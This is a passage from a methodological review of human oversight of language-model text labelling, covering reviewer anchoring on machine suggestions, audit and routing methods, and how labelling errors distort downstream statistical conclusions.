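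Agreement between annotators is weaker evidence of quality when they have seen the same machine suggestion, since they may agree only because both accepted it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues note that some studies reporting good quality from pre-annotation had measured it by agreement. They also cite earlier work in which mistakes in pre-annotated data were more systematic than those people made unaided. A majority vote among five annotators removes many random errors but does little about an error that all five took from the same suggestion.

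*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a tool for testing AI applications in which reviewers see candidate labels from a language model acting as a judge. The reviewers' labels become the trusted reference set, and the tool uses only judge models that agree with it well enough. To reduce automation bias, reviewers have to choose a label themselves and cannot simply approve the judge's, but they still see its suggestion. In two of the three assisted conditions that Schroeder and colleagues tested, people also had to enter every label themselves, and the overlap between their labels and GPT-4's still exceeded 80%.

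In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, experts decided the final reference labels after seeing a model's suggestions. The team also had two people independently annotate 760 records. Such a sample can show how the suggestions influenced the labels only if the annotators work without seeing them.

### Which mistakes do reviewers catch?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues chose a task whose right answers experts had already established, unlike Schroeder and colleagues, who chose one on which reasonable people disagree. Their 2,784 online participants looked at tables from company reports and judged statements such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers, not an AI, wrote the suggestions, so that they could control which were wrong and how.

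They varied three things, which gave eight conditions:

- whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one;
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong;
- whether the most accurate tenth of participants could earn a bonus of £0.75.

Each participant saw ten tables, but the researchers scored only the last seven, four of which came with a wrong suggestion. Participants judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly, a modest result given that rejecting all seven would have scored 57%.

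How often participants noticed a mistake depended heavily on its type. They noticed 82% of misspelt values, such as a figure with a wrong digit, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category in the table. They noticed only 31% of mistakes that they could recognize only by understanding the annotation rules.

Much of the 31% probably reflects ignorance of the rules rather than blind trust in the machine. For one table, from the company BlackBerry, the AI's suggestion was correct, but people could recognise this only if they knew two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% judged it correctly. People who simply trusted the AI would have done very well on that table. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it measures how well people check suggestions but not how much the suggestions change their answers.

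The result on required corrections is weaker than it sounds in the abstract, where Beck, Eckman and colleagues write that the requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The extra work of supplying a replacement discouraged both good and bad changes, so people left more wrong values in place but also changed fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the raw comparison, at 68% against 66%, and no different in the regression, which accounted for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI.

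When a codebook has 20 categories, a reviewer who rejects the machine's label still has to find a better one. That burden hardly exists in the invented study, where rejecting "hostile" means choosing "not hostile".

The bonus had no meaningful effect. It may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best on a task that was too hard for them. People whose first three suggestions were wrong were also no better at catching later mistakes than people whose first three were correct. But three suggestions are few, and the experiment doesn't show whether a reviewer becomes more trusting after a thousand good ones.

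Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views left more mistakes in place. Sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct values. This pattern held after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

Reviewers who readily reject suggestions had an advantage in this experiment because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so the result may not be a good reason for a team to recruit sceptics. If the model is right 89% of the time, as in the invented study, such reviewers have many more chances to replace a correct label with a wrong one.

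### What would a full review leave behind?

If the blind human labels are correct, the invented model, with its 11% error rate, probably got about 1,100 of the 10,000 labels wrong. If reviewers catch 77% of these errors, as participants did with figures from the wrong part of a table, about 250 remain. If they catch 31%, as participants did with errors that depended on the rules, about 760 remain. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has shown that people catch errors in posts at the same rates as in emissions tables. But the model's trouble with sarcasm looks more like a rule error than a mistyped number, because a reviewer has to know how the codebook treats a sarcastic insult to catch it.

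Reviewers can cancel the benefit of their corrections by changing labels that were already right. Reviewers who catch 31% of the mistakes correct about 340 labels. If they also wrongly change 4% of the 8,900 correct labels, they add about 356 mistakes. The dataset is then slightly worse than it was before the review, though the professor could still report that people had checked every label.

### Do experts resist the pull?

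Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers may be unusually easy to influence. The clearest evidence that experts can be influenced too comes from a very small study, Choi, Akter and colleagues' *The LLM Effect* (2024). Four policy experts analysed interviews about AI policy in India. In the first stage, two saw a list of topics that GPT-4 had drawn up, and the other two worked unaided. The unaided pair arrived at 27 topics, while the assisted pair arrived at 12, mostly by merging or deleting GPT-4's suggestions. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, including five that GPT-4 had missed entirely. One of those five was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though it took up little of the interviews.

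In the second stage, each expert assigned topics to the paragraphs of one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without them. Their average agreement with GPT-4 (Cohen's kappa) was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and it was higher with suggestions for all four experts. Unlike the crowd workers, they also worked faster with suggestions, averaging 225 words a minute instead of 96. These averages exclude one expert who was delayed by interruptions, and the gains of the other three ranged from under 20% to nearly fourfold. The study shows that suggestions can anchor experts on an open-ended task, but four people are too few to give a good estimate of how strongly they would affect a typical expert.

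Some evidence points the other way. Beck, Lee and colleagues had 21 social science students sort German tweets about Covid-19 measures into four categories: unrelated, comment, support and refute. Seven students worked unaided. Seven saw suggestions from a classifier trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets, and seven saw suggestions from a version that, in the second round, also learned from their own answers. On 60 test tweets, the unaided students were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% and 83% for the two assisted groups. The assisted students rejected more than a quarter of the suggestions, and were no more likely to accept them in the second round than in the first.

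The gain in accuracy is good evidence that correct suggestions help untrained people, but the study hardly tested whether they can resist wrong ones. The test tweets came from the 200 that the classifier had learned from, and the suggestions for the 91% group matched the experts' labels 97% of the time. A student who accepted every suggestion would have beaten the group's average.

The rejections are better evidence of independence, although the other tweets had no expert labels to show how many rejections were right. Some clearly were right. For example, the classifier had treated a tweet about the fashion model Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit as a comment on government policy, a mistake that is easy for a person to spot. The researchers also discarded the work of one student who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion.

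Several older studies that Beck, Lee and colleagues cite found no measurable bias when experts reviewed suggestions in specialised work such as grammatical tagging and annotating clinical texts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found conflicting results on whether domain experts show automation bias, even among systems that all offered a single recommendation. It also reports that experts depend less on a system's explanation of a particular recommendation, because they can often decide from the raw data. This may explain some of the conflict. A linguist who already knows that a word is a verb can see that "noun" is wrong, but Choi's policy experts had no correct list of topics in mind to compare with GPT-4's.

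*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tests this more closely, though with medical questions instead of labels. In the experiment, 46 dermatology physicians answered each question alone, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and then kept or changed their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the system's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

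When a physician was initially right and the system wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases, or 65%. Physicians did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no cited source supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign the apparent support at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, these were specialists who had committed to an answer before seeing the system's. A labelling tool that displays the model's reasons next to its label might have a similar effect on reviewers.

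*WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what texts in several languages reveal about the speaker, hides the model's output until annotators have made a first judgement, citing Choi's and Schroeder's experiments as the reason. The model's answers were still useful afterwards. On texts where people and the model had tended to disagree, the original human labels often caught only about half of the true cases. The model sometimes found cases that people had missed, such as a speaker who reveals a vegetarian diet by complaining that a dish doesn't look vegetarian. The project had selected these texts for their disagreements, so the human annotators probably did better on the rest.

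*AnnoABSA* (2026) describes a user study of whether AI suggestions save annotators time. Eight experienced annotators each worked one session with suggestions and one without, in a balanced order. The same design could measure anchoring if the researchers also compared both sets of labels with those of people who never saw the suggestions.

### Do newer models make these results obsolete?

Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and Choi and colleagues used another version of GPT-4. Current models are much more capable, so the effects may differ in size. If a model already agrees closely with people who label without seeing its suggestions, showing them the suggestions can raise its F1 only slightly, and a rise from 0.47 to 0.79 would be impossible. If the model also makes fewer wrong suggestions, reviewers have fewer errors to miss.

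The age of the models matters less for the experiments' findings about people. In the study by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, the researchers supplied the suggestions, so no model's ability affected the detection rates. The rates do depend on the kind of mistake reviewers face, which is likely to change as models improve.

As models improve, they should make fewer obvious mistakes, and a larger share of the mistakes that remain should be in hard cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* offers some support for this. Agreement between human experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where language models disagreed with one another. A reviewer who is unsure of the right label has little basis for rejecting the suggested one.

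Suppose the team in the invented study switches to a model that makes half as many mistakes, 550 instead of 1,100. If the old mistakes were all of a kind that reviewers catch 77% of the time, about 250 would remain after review. If the new ones all concern the rules, and reviewers catch 31% of them, about 380 would remain. The team would then end up with more wrong labels from the more accurate model, and a person would have approved each one.

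## How can people oversee machine labelling, and what does each method miss?

Having people review every label is expensive, and the experiments on reviewers suggest that they would still miss many mistakes. A team can instead test the model before using it, send only the doubtful items to people, audit a sample, or focus review on the categories where mistakes do the most harm. People check different items under each method, so the mistakes they miss also differ.

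A test of effective oversight comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a team of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers. They had high-risk AI systems in mind, such as software that ranks university applicants, but the test fits labelling too. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

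- Causal power: she can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores by default.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to notice a problem and choose a remedy. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can deprive her of this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
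- Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly, and no other interest pulls her away from it.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with the right intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much a given setting needs.

In the invented study, the professor has causal power because she can hold back the paper. The assistant who labelled posts blind has some of the knowledge. Neither meets all four conditions alone. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility, but only if each has the power, the knowledge and the self-control. They mention that the definition could be extended to groups, but do not extend it. The team therefore needs a step that brings the assistant's knowledge to the professor, such as a meeting where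 she reads the 55 mismatches before deciding whether to use the labels.

Power and knowledge may also affect each other. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. How knowledgeable people felt is a poor measure of what they knew, but a reviewer who believes that her corrections change nothing has little reason to look closely.

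### Testing the model before release

The most direct method is to compare the model with people on a sample, and to use the model only if it does well enough. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, set out a workflow for this:

1. The researchers write a codebook and give the model the same instructions as the human annotators.
2. The model labels 250 texts that people have already labelled, and the researchers compare the two sets of labels.
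3. The researchers study the model's mistakes and revise the instructions.
4. The model labels 1,000 other texts that people have also labelled. Only this second score counts as evidence of how well the model does.

The fourth step matters because the researchers have fitted the revised instructions to the first 250 texts. If the professor in the invented study adds a rule about sarcasm after reading the 55 mismatches, she needs new posts, rather than the same 500, to show that the rule works.

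Pangakis and Wolken tried the workflow with GPT-4 on 27 labelling tasks from 11 published social science studies. The tasks included deciding whether a speech in Congress favoured immigration and whether a killing in Syria was targeted. The human labels sat in password-protected archives or came directly from the original researchers, so GPT-4 had probably not met them during training. Its scores varied widely:

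| Measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Accuracy was at least 67% on all 27 tasks. But on nine of them, either most of the cases the model flagged were wrong (precision below 0.5) or it missed more than half of the true cases (recall below 0.5). A team that checked only accuracy would have missed these problems. Revising the instructions usually helped only a little.

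The scores are for GPT-4 as it was in 2023, and a current model would probably do better. The scores also differed widely between similar tasks, and that finding is less dated. On a single collection of political speeches, F1 was 0.81 for one task and 0.26 for another. A good result on one category is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the texts are the same.

An earlier version of the work, *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023), advises researchers to either refine the codebook and test again on newly labelled data, or stop using the model for that category, if it does poorly on the held-out texts. It also advises checking between 250 and 1,250 items, with more for rare categories.

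The workflow lets the researchers set the pass mark, which makes the fourth condition, fitting intentions, harder to meet. In the invented study, the model's precision is 110 / 155, or 71%. A professor who has already paid for 10,000 labels will find it easy to decide that 71% is good enough. Her judgement is more credible if she wrote down her minimum before she saw the score.

Testing before release does well on power, since the team can still easily reject the model. It also takes little of people's attention, because they label a limited number of posts in the ordinary way. Its weak point is knowledge, because the team learns how often the model goes wrong but not which of the 9,500 other labels are wrong. The result also applies only to the model the team tested. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* therefore recommends keeping a fixed audit set, running it again whenever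 the model's version or settings change, and pausing the work if agreement drops.

Pangakis and Wolken also suggest that people could read everything the model flags and remove the false alarms, because GPT-4's recall was higher than its precision on 20 of the 27 tasks. The team that studied delusional spirals in chat logs did this for messages about suicide and violence. In the invented study, people would read the 3,000 posts that the model labelled hostile and, judging by the sample, remove about 870 of them. They would not read the other 7,000, which probably include about 200 hostile posts. Because this review removes false alarms but doesn't find missed posts, the measured share of hostile posts would fall from 30% to about 21%, slightly below the true share of about 23% that the sample suggests.

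### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Routing by confidence means people label the items the model seems least sure about. This method needs a measure of the model's uncertainty, and the model's own statement that it is "90% sure" may be a poor one.

*CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi, Ziems and colleagues, 2023) takes the measure from the model's behaviour. The researchers ask for the same label several times with differently worded prompts and look at how much the answers vary. They can express the variation as entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out:

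$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers that chose category $k$. If five prompts all produce "hostile", the entropy is 0. If three produce "hostile" and two "not hostile", it is about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two categories. People then label the posts with the highest entropy and keep the model's labels for the rest. Dividing the work this way produced labels up to 21% better than sending posts to people at random.

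Pangakis and Wolken gave GPT-4 the same prompt at least five times, with a setting that adds some randomness, and recorded how often it repeated its most common answer. About 85% of the labels were unanimous, and these were clearly more accurate than the others. If a team had 10,000 posts and the same share of unanimous labels, it would send about 1,500 posts to people to check.

Wang, Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, have a language model label each item and explain its choice. A separate verifier model then scores how likely the label is to be right, and can use the explanation as evidence. People relabel the items with the lowest scores. The verifier can in principle flag a label that the first model would repeat every time, which a consistency measure cannot do.

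Suppose the team in the invented study routes 2,000 of its 10,000 posts to people, and these posts contain 660 (60%) of the model's roughly 1,100 wrong labels. If people label the 2,000 posts blind and get them all right, 440 errors remain among the 8,000 posts that nobody reads, a rate of 5.5%. A random sample of 2,000 posts would have contained only about 220 errors, a third as many, and left 880 uncorrected.

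That advantage depends on people labelling the routed posts without seeing the model's answer. In the experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, participants caught only 31% of errors about the rules. If people who see the model's answer catch its mistakes at the same rate, they correct about 205 labels and leave 895 errors, which is no better than if they had labelled a random 2,000 posts blind.

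Unlike the errors that people caught, the 440 that remain are mistakes the model makes without any sign of uncertainty. If it labels every sarcastic insult as hostility, regardless of the codebook's definition, it will do so under all five prompts, and the routing system will treat the answer as safe. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* gives an extreme example of models that answer consistently but disagree with each other. When six models repeatedly chose the better of two business plans, one picked plan A every time and another picked plan B in 85% of its answers.

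Repeating the labelling may become a less useful check as models improve. In a 2026 study of humanitarian interviews, the better models hardly ever changed their answer over seven runs, yet they disagreed with the human labels on roughly 7% to 18% of the interviews. Having people review only the unstable answers would have caught few of those mistakes. Comparing the answers from different models or prompts may still reveal some of them.

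A person who labels routed posts controls the labels on those posts only. She sees that a third of the model's labels on them were wrong (660 of 2,000), but she can't tell from this how the model did on the 8,000 easy posts, so somebody has to look at those as well.

### Auditing the labels nobody read

In a random audit, the team draws some of the accepted labels by chance and has people check them. Suppose people check 300 of the 8,000 and find no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of a clean audit would be about

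$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If 1% of the labels were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random checks would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.049. The chance would be even lower at higher error rates. So if an audit of 300 labels finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For any audit that finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives the approximate upper limit. This is 3% for 100 checks, 1% for 300 and 0.3% for 1,000.

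In the invented study, where the error rate is 5.5%, auditors who check 300 labels should find 16 or 17 mistakes. If they find 16, the team can estimate that about 5% of the labels on unread posts are wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 9%. The professor can then publish that error rate, but she still can't tell which unread posts are mislabelled.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every mistake, but they may miss some if they see the accepted label first. If they notice only 31% of the errors, a clean audit of 300 posts shows only that fewer than 1% of the labels have an error the auditors would notice. The real error rate could be as high as about 3.2%, which is 1% divided by 0.31. Blind labelling avoids this problem and adds little work for 300 posts.

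A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one category. Suppose that 80 of the 8,000 posts contain veiled threats, and that the model mislabels 40 of these but labels every other post correctly. Only 0.5% of all the labels are wrong, so "below 1%" would be true. A random sample of 300 posts would include about three of the threats on average, and there is a 22% chance that the audit would find no errors, even though the model mislabels half of the threats.

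A team can check a sample from each category separately. If 30 checks in a category find no errors, its error rate is probably below about 10%. But the categories are based on the model's labels, so checking 30 posts labelled as threats will reveal false alarms but no missed threats, which are among the posts labelled harmless. To find those, the team needs another way to pick out likely cases, such as a list of words, reports from users or a second model, and then has to read posts that the first model labelled harmless.

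### Closer checks where mistakes matter most

A team can read more of the material where a labelling mistake would do the most harm. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for doing this with interviews with refugees. The study is a preprint. KoboToolbox ran it and has an interest in the result, because it makes data-collection software with an AI coding feature.

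The researchers wrote outlines for 150 interviews and had a language model turn them into answers to a question about unmet needs in a refugee camp. They used invented interviews because real refugees had not agreed to this use of their words. Two experienced people independently chose the main need in each interview from a codebook of nine categories, including food, physical safety and "inclusivity", which covers discrimination. They disagreed on only 5.3% of the interviews, and a lead researcher settled those. The team then tested 46 versions and settings of current models with the same codebook.

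Of the 46 models, 32 reached 0.80, a common standard of reliability, on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance. The best reached 0.92 and the worst 0.17. Even the reliable models did worse on some categories than others. Marston and colleagues looked closely at 14 of them and found that 13 had particular trouble with physical safety, 11 with income, 10 with water and sanitation, and only three with medical needs. People tend to say directly that they need medicine, but someone who feels unsafe may describe what happened on the way to the well without using the word "safety".

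On this basis the researchers propose two levels of review:

- For food and medical treatment, people check a sample of the interviews, along with any output that is flagged as wrong or unusable.
- For physical safety, discrimination, income, and water and sanitation, people review the interviews systematically.

This helps reviewers more than a random audit would, because they can see where the model is weak. But the sorting depends on the model's own labels, and six of the study's 14 models did poorly at recognising discrimination. They tended to label these cases as the service that the person had been denied. If a clinic turns a woman away because of her ethnicity and the model labels her interview "medical treatment", her case gets only spot checks. Marston and colleagues recognise that a label such as "food" can hide a more serious need, and they ask for software that shows reviewers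 the secondary themes in each interview as well as the main one.

The part about flagged outputs is harder to carry out than it sounds. Software can detect a blank answer, but the study counted an answer as "incorrect" when it clashed with ratings that human coders had already given the interview. In a real camp nobody would have made those ratings, so the team would need some other warning sign. Marston and colleagues also did not test the two levels of review, so it is unknown how many mistakes reviewers would catch or how much time they would save.

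Marston and colleagues describe accountability as distributed across the design of the codebook and prompt, the choice of model, the review procedure, and the organisation's decisions about how to use the results. This is fair to reviewers, who should not be blamed for a manager's choice of a cheap model, but it is useful only if each part has a named owner. Otherwise, if an aid agency misses a pattern of violence, the codebook's author, the software team and the reviewer can each blame the others, and nobody has to explain the failure.

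### Changing what the reviewer sees

A team that still wants people to review the model's labels can change the interface to protect the reviewers' judgement. The evidence for the three commonly suggested changes is uneven.

Sterz and colleagues suggest having people label each item before they see the model's answer, to limit anchoring. They also cite research in which making people think about a case before deciding partly countered anchoring, although people liked the system less. The dermatologists in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues answered first and still sometimes gave up a right answer after seeing the system's. That experiment had no group that saw the system's answer from the start, so it can't show how much the order helped. But if the software saves the first answer, the team keeps an independent label, so the method is worth using even if it has little effect on the final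 label.

People can also choose a label from the full list instead of clicking "approve", as in *Project Kaleidoscope*. In the project's three-week pilot, eight testers in four teams reviewed about 40 outputs. The pilot did not compare this design with a plain approval button, so it could not show the design's effect, and the results of Schroeder and colleagues give reason to doubt that effect.

The project's tool also checks its automated judges against the human labels. A judge passes if its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for each category, is above 0.5. If no judge passes, the tool withholds the score and requests more human review. The human labels can therefore block a score, but the default threshold is low. In the invented study, a model that labelled every post "not hostile" would score 0.43, so a model could pass and still be little better than useless. The researchers behind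 the tool also warn that teams who run evaluations often may skip the human step.

The third measure is to plant some wrong labels among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the team plants 50 wrong labels and reviewers correct 30 of them, or 60%. If they also correct 300 of the model's own mistakes, the team can estimate that the model made 300 / 0.6 = 500 mistakes and that 200 remain. The estimate holds only if the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones. Reviewers who catch every obvious planted mistake, such as "hostile" on a birthday greeting, may still miss mislabelled sarcasm. The team must also remove the planted labels before it analyses the data.

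For labelling, planted errors are more a proposal than a tested safeguard. Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran an experiment using wrong suggestions they had written themselves. It shows that planted errors can measure how many mistakes people catch, but not that people become more careful when they know some labels are false. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence for a related idea, that people who see a system's errors in training can get better at spotting them later.

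All three measures mainly improve knowledge, but a tired or bored reviewer needs a different kind of help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to stimulating work and autonomy, and fitting intentions to job satisfaction. Checking 10,000 short posts offers little stimulation, autonomy or satisfaction. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to file a report each time they override a system may leave a wrong output alone for fear that they can't justify the change. A team that wants a written reason for every correction should therefore also ask for reasons for some acceptances.

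### When should the model's label not decide?

Sometimes the better choice is to keep the decision away from the model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a preliminary protocol for research on business strategy, lists settings in which researchers should avoid model labels or treat them only as advice under strict human oversight:

- assessments of individuals with serious consequences, such as hiring, performance reviews and clinical diagnosis;
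- culturally sensitive labels that depend on a person's understanding of the context;
- technical or proprietary material that the model is unlikely to have learned about;
- concepts whose meaning is contested, where disagreement between experts is itself informative;
- work in which mistakes cost more than the model saves.

The list is stricter than it looks. Whether a post is hostile can depend on culture, and reasonable people disagree about what counts as hostile, so the invented study might fall under two of the five headings. Much research on hate speech and political conflict would too. Treating the machine's label as advice does not easily solve the problem, because people who see a suggestion tend to move towards it. A team that takes the list seriously would have people label such posts before seeing the machine's label.

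For other work, the protocol calls for researchers to decide in advance what will trigger human review. A kappa below 0.4 between different prompts or models should lead to human review or a redesign of the study. Near ties between two labels and outputs that don't fit the required format also trigger review. Two people then review each of these cases blind, a further step settles their disagreements, and the team reports how often people overturned the model's label.

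These rules make it harder for a team to make decisions that favour its argument, because it commits itself before it knows which labels will help. The protocol's experiments support the concern behind the rules. Adding a famous investor's or entrepreneur's endorsement to a business plan moved the model's choice by 12 to 13 percentage points compared with an unknown name. The experiments show how unstable labels can be, but the researchers did not test whether their triggers catch wrong labels. If every prompt and every model misreads sarcasm in the same way, kappa will be high and no trigger will go off. The researchers also leave open how best to divide the work between people and models.

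### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the person sees | What it can miss | What the person can vouch for afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind test before release | A random sample, without the model's labels | Individual errors outside the sample; later changes to the model | How often this version of the model errs on this task |
| Review of flagged items | Everything the model put in one category | Cases the model failed to flag | The items that stayed in the category |
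| Routing by confidence | The items on which the model seems unsure | Confident mistakes | The labels people assigned, but not the rest |
| Random audit | A random sample of accepted labels | Rare categories with many errors | An overall error rate, if the audit was blind |
| Review by category | All items in risky categories, samples of others | Serious cases filed under a safe category | The categories that people read in full |
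| Full review with a safer interface | Every item, with the model's label at some point | Mistakes that look plausible | Each first answer, if people gave it before seeing the model's |
| Preset triggers | Near ties, failed outputs and sets with low agreement | Mistakes that all prompts and models share | That the team followed its own rules, and how often people overturned the model |

Reading more posts does not necessarily leave fewer errors. In the invented study, reviewers who see the model's labels on all 10,000 posts and catch 31% of the mistakes leave about 760 errors, even if they never change a correct label to a wrong one. Having people label 2,000 of the posts without seeing the model's labels leaves 440, assuming those posts contain 60% of the errors. Including the original 500 posts and an audit of 300 more, the team then reads at most 2,800 posts. The team also learns from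 the audit whether the 60% assumption was wrong, which it could not learn from the full review.

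## What do labelling errors do to a study's conclusions?

A team that tests, routes and audits its labels will still publish some wrong ones, and how much damage they do depends on what the team calculates. For a simple share, mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. In the invented study, the model's 10 misses in the sample cancel 10 of its 45 false alarms. The other 35 raise the share by 35 / 500, or 7 percentage points. Labelling more posts doesn't reduce this error. If the same model labelled a million posts, its share would still be about 7 points too high, with a tiny margin of error around the wrong figure.

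### When errors line up with the question

Most studies compare groups, and a comparison can be wrong even when the overall share is right. Suppose the professor wants to know whether anonymous accounts are more hostile than named ones. She has 5,000 posts from each group, and 24% are actually hostile in both. The model wrongly labels 3.5% of the anonymous posts as hostile, perhaps because they contain more slang. It also wrongly labels 3.5% of the named posts as not hostile.

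This model labels 96.5% of the posts correctly, and its overall estimate that 24% are hostile is exactly right. Yet it labels 27.5% of anonymous posts as hostile and only 20.5% of named ones. With so many posts, this false gap of 7 points is about eight times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so it would be statistically significant on any ordinary test.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which is about using models in place of human participants, gives the algebra for this case. Let $Z$ be 1 for an anonymous account and 0 for a named one, let $\beta_1$ be the true difference between the groups, and let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error on each post. If the average error is $+\delta/2$ in one group and $-\delta/2$ in the other, and the groups are equally large, a regression on the machine's labels gives

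$$\tilde\beta_1 = \beta_1 + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)} = \beta_1 + \frac{\delta/4}{1/4} = \beta_1 + \delta$$

In the example, $\beta_1$ is 0 and $\delta$ is 0.07. The number of posts does not appear in the result, so more data cannot remove the error.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that when labels are the outcome of a linear regression, the estimates are unbiased only if the labelling errors average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. A single accuracy figure can't establish this. If the professor also wanted to account for the platform, the topic and the month, she would need to know the model's average error in every combination of them, and 500 posts would soon be too few to estimate it.

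Some labelling errors distort a study's conclusions less than others. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates this with simulated data on students, in which a score for how specific their goals are predicts their performance. Systematic error in the goal scores, as when a model scores every text too high by the same amount, left the estimated slope at about 0.49, essentially the same as with error-free scores. Random error weakened the estimated relationship, an effect known as attenuation bias.

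When labels have only two values, even errors that are equally common in both groups shrink the measured difference between them. The invented model catches 92% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 12% of the others. If those rates were the same in both groups, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as about 8, which is 10 × (0.92 − 0.12). The professor would then underestimate a real difference, which is less serious than announcing a false one.

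Models also differ in the direction of their errors. According to *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a lenient model can make an online community look safer than it is, while one that favours neutral labels can make public opinion look less polarised. A researcher who changes models halfway through a project could therefore reverse a finding without changing the analysis. For the same reason, the model with the best average F1 may be the wrong choice if another gets the proportion of each category right.

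Labelling errors can make a study's confidence intervals unreliable even when most labels are correct. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions, but theirs contained it in only about 40. They also estimated the shares of categories in real datasets. On one about misinformation, a model with 78% accuracy was used, and its estimates were off by 9 percentage points on average, with intervals that contained the true share less than 1% of the time.

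### How often does the conclusion change?

The term "LLM hacking" comes from the largest test of this problem. It covers any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. The term is modelled on p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result becomes statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 5% of the time.

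The researchers who coined the term repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, such as identifying misinformation about Covid-19 or the political leaning of a party manifesto. They used 18 models and several prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran the same regression with human labels and with machine labels, and compared the conclusions.

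| Error | What the machine's labels do | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive (Type I) | Show a difference that the human labels don't | 26% | 26% |
| False negative (Type II) | Miss a difference that the human labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Wrong sign (Type S) | Show a real difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk | Half the sum of the three rates | 31% | 50% |

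The researchers define the overall risk as

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{\text{Type I} + \text{Type II} + \text{Type S}}{2}$$

The false-positive rate applies to hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference, and the other two rates apply to hypotheses where they do. Dividing by two gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight, so the 31% is the chance of a wrong conclusion if half of all tested effects are real, not the share of published findings that are wrong.

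GPT-4o and the best of the larger open models had error rates of about 31%. The smallest models had error rates of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random. GPT-4o missed and reversed fewer real differences than the tiny Llama model, but it produced as many false positives. Both models' false positive rates were about five times the 5% limit that a significance test is supposed to ensure.

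Highly accurate labels did not guarantee a sound conclusion. In one task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Strong agreement between human annotators didn't predict a low risk of wrong conclusions either. When GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a significant difference, the estimated size of that difference was within 10% of the estimate from human labels in only 2.7% of cases.

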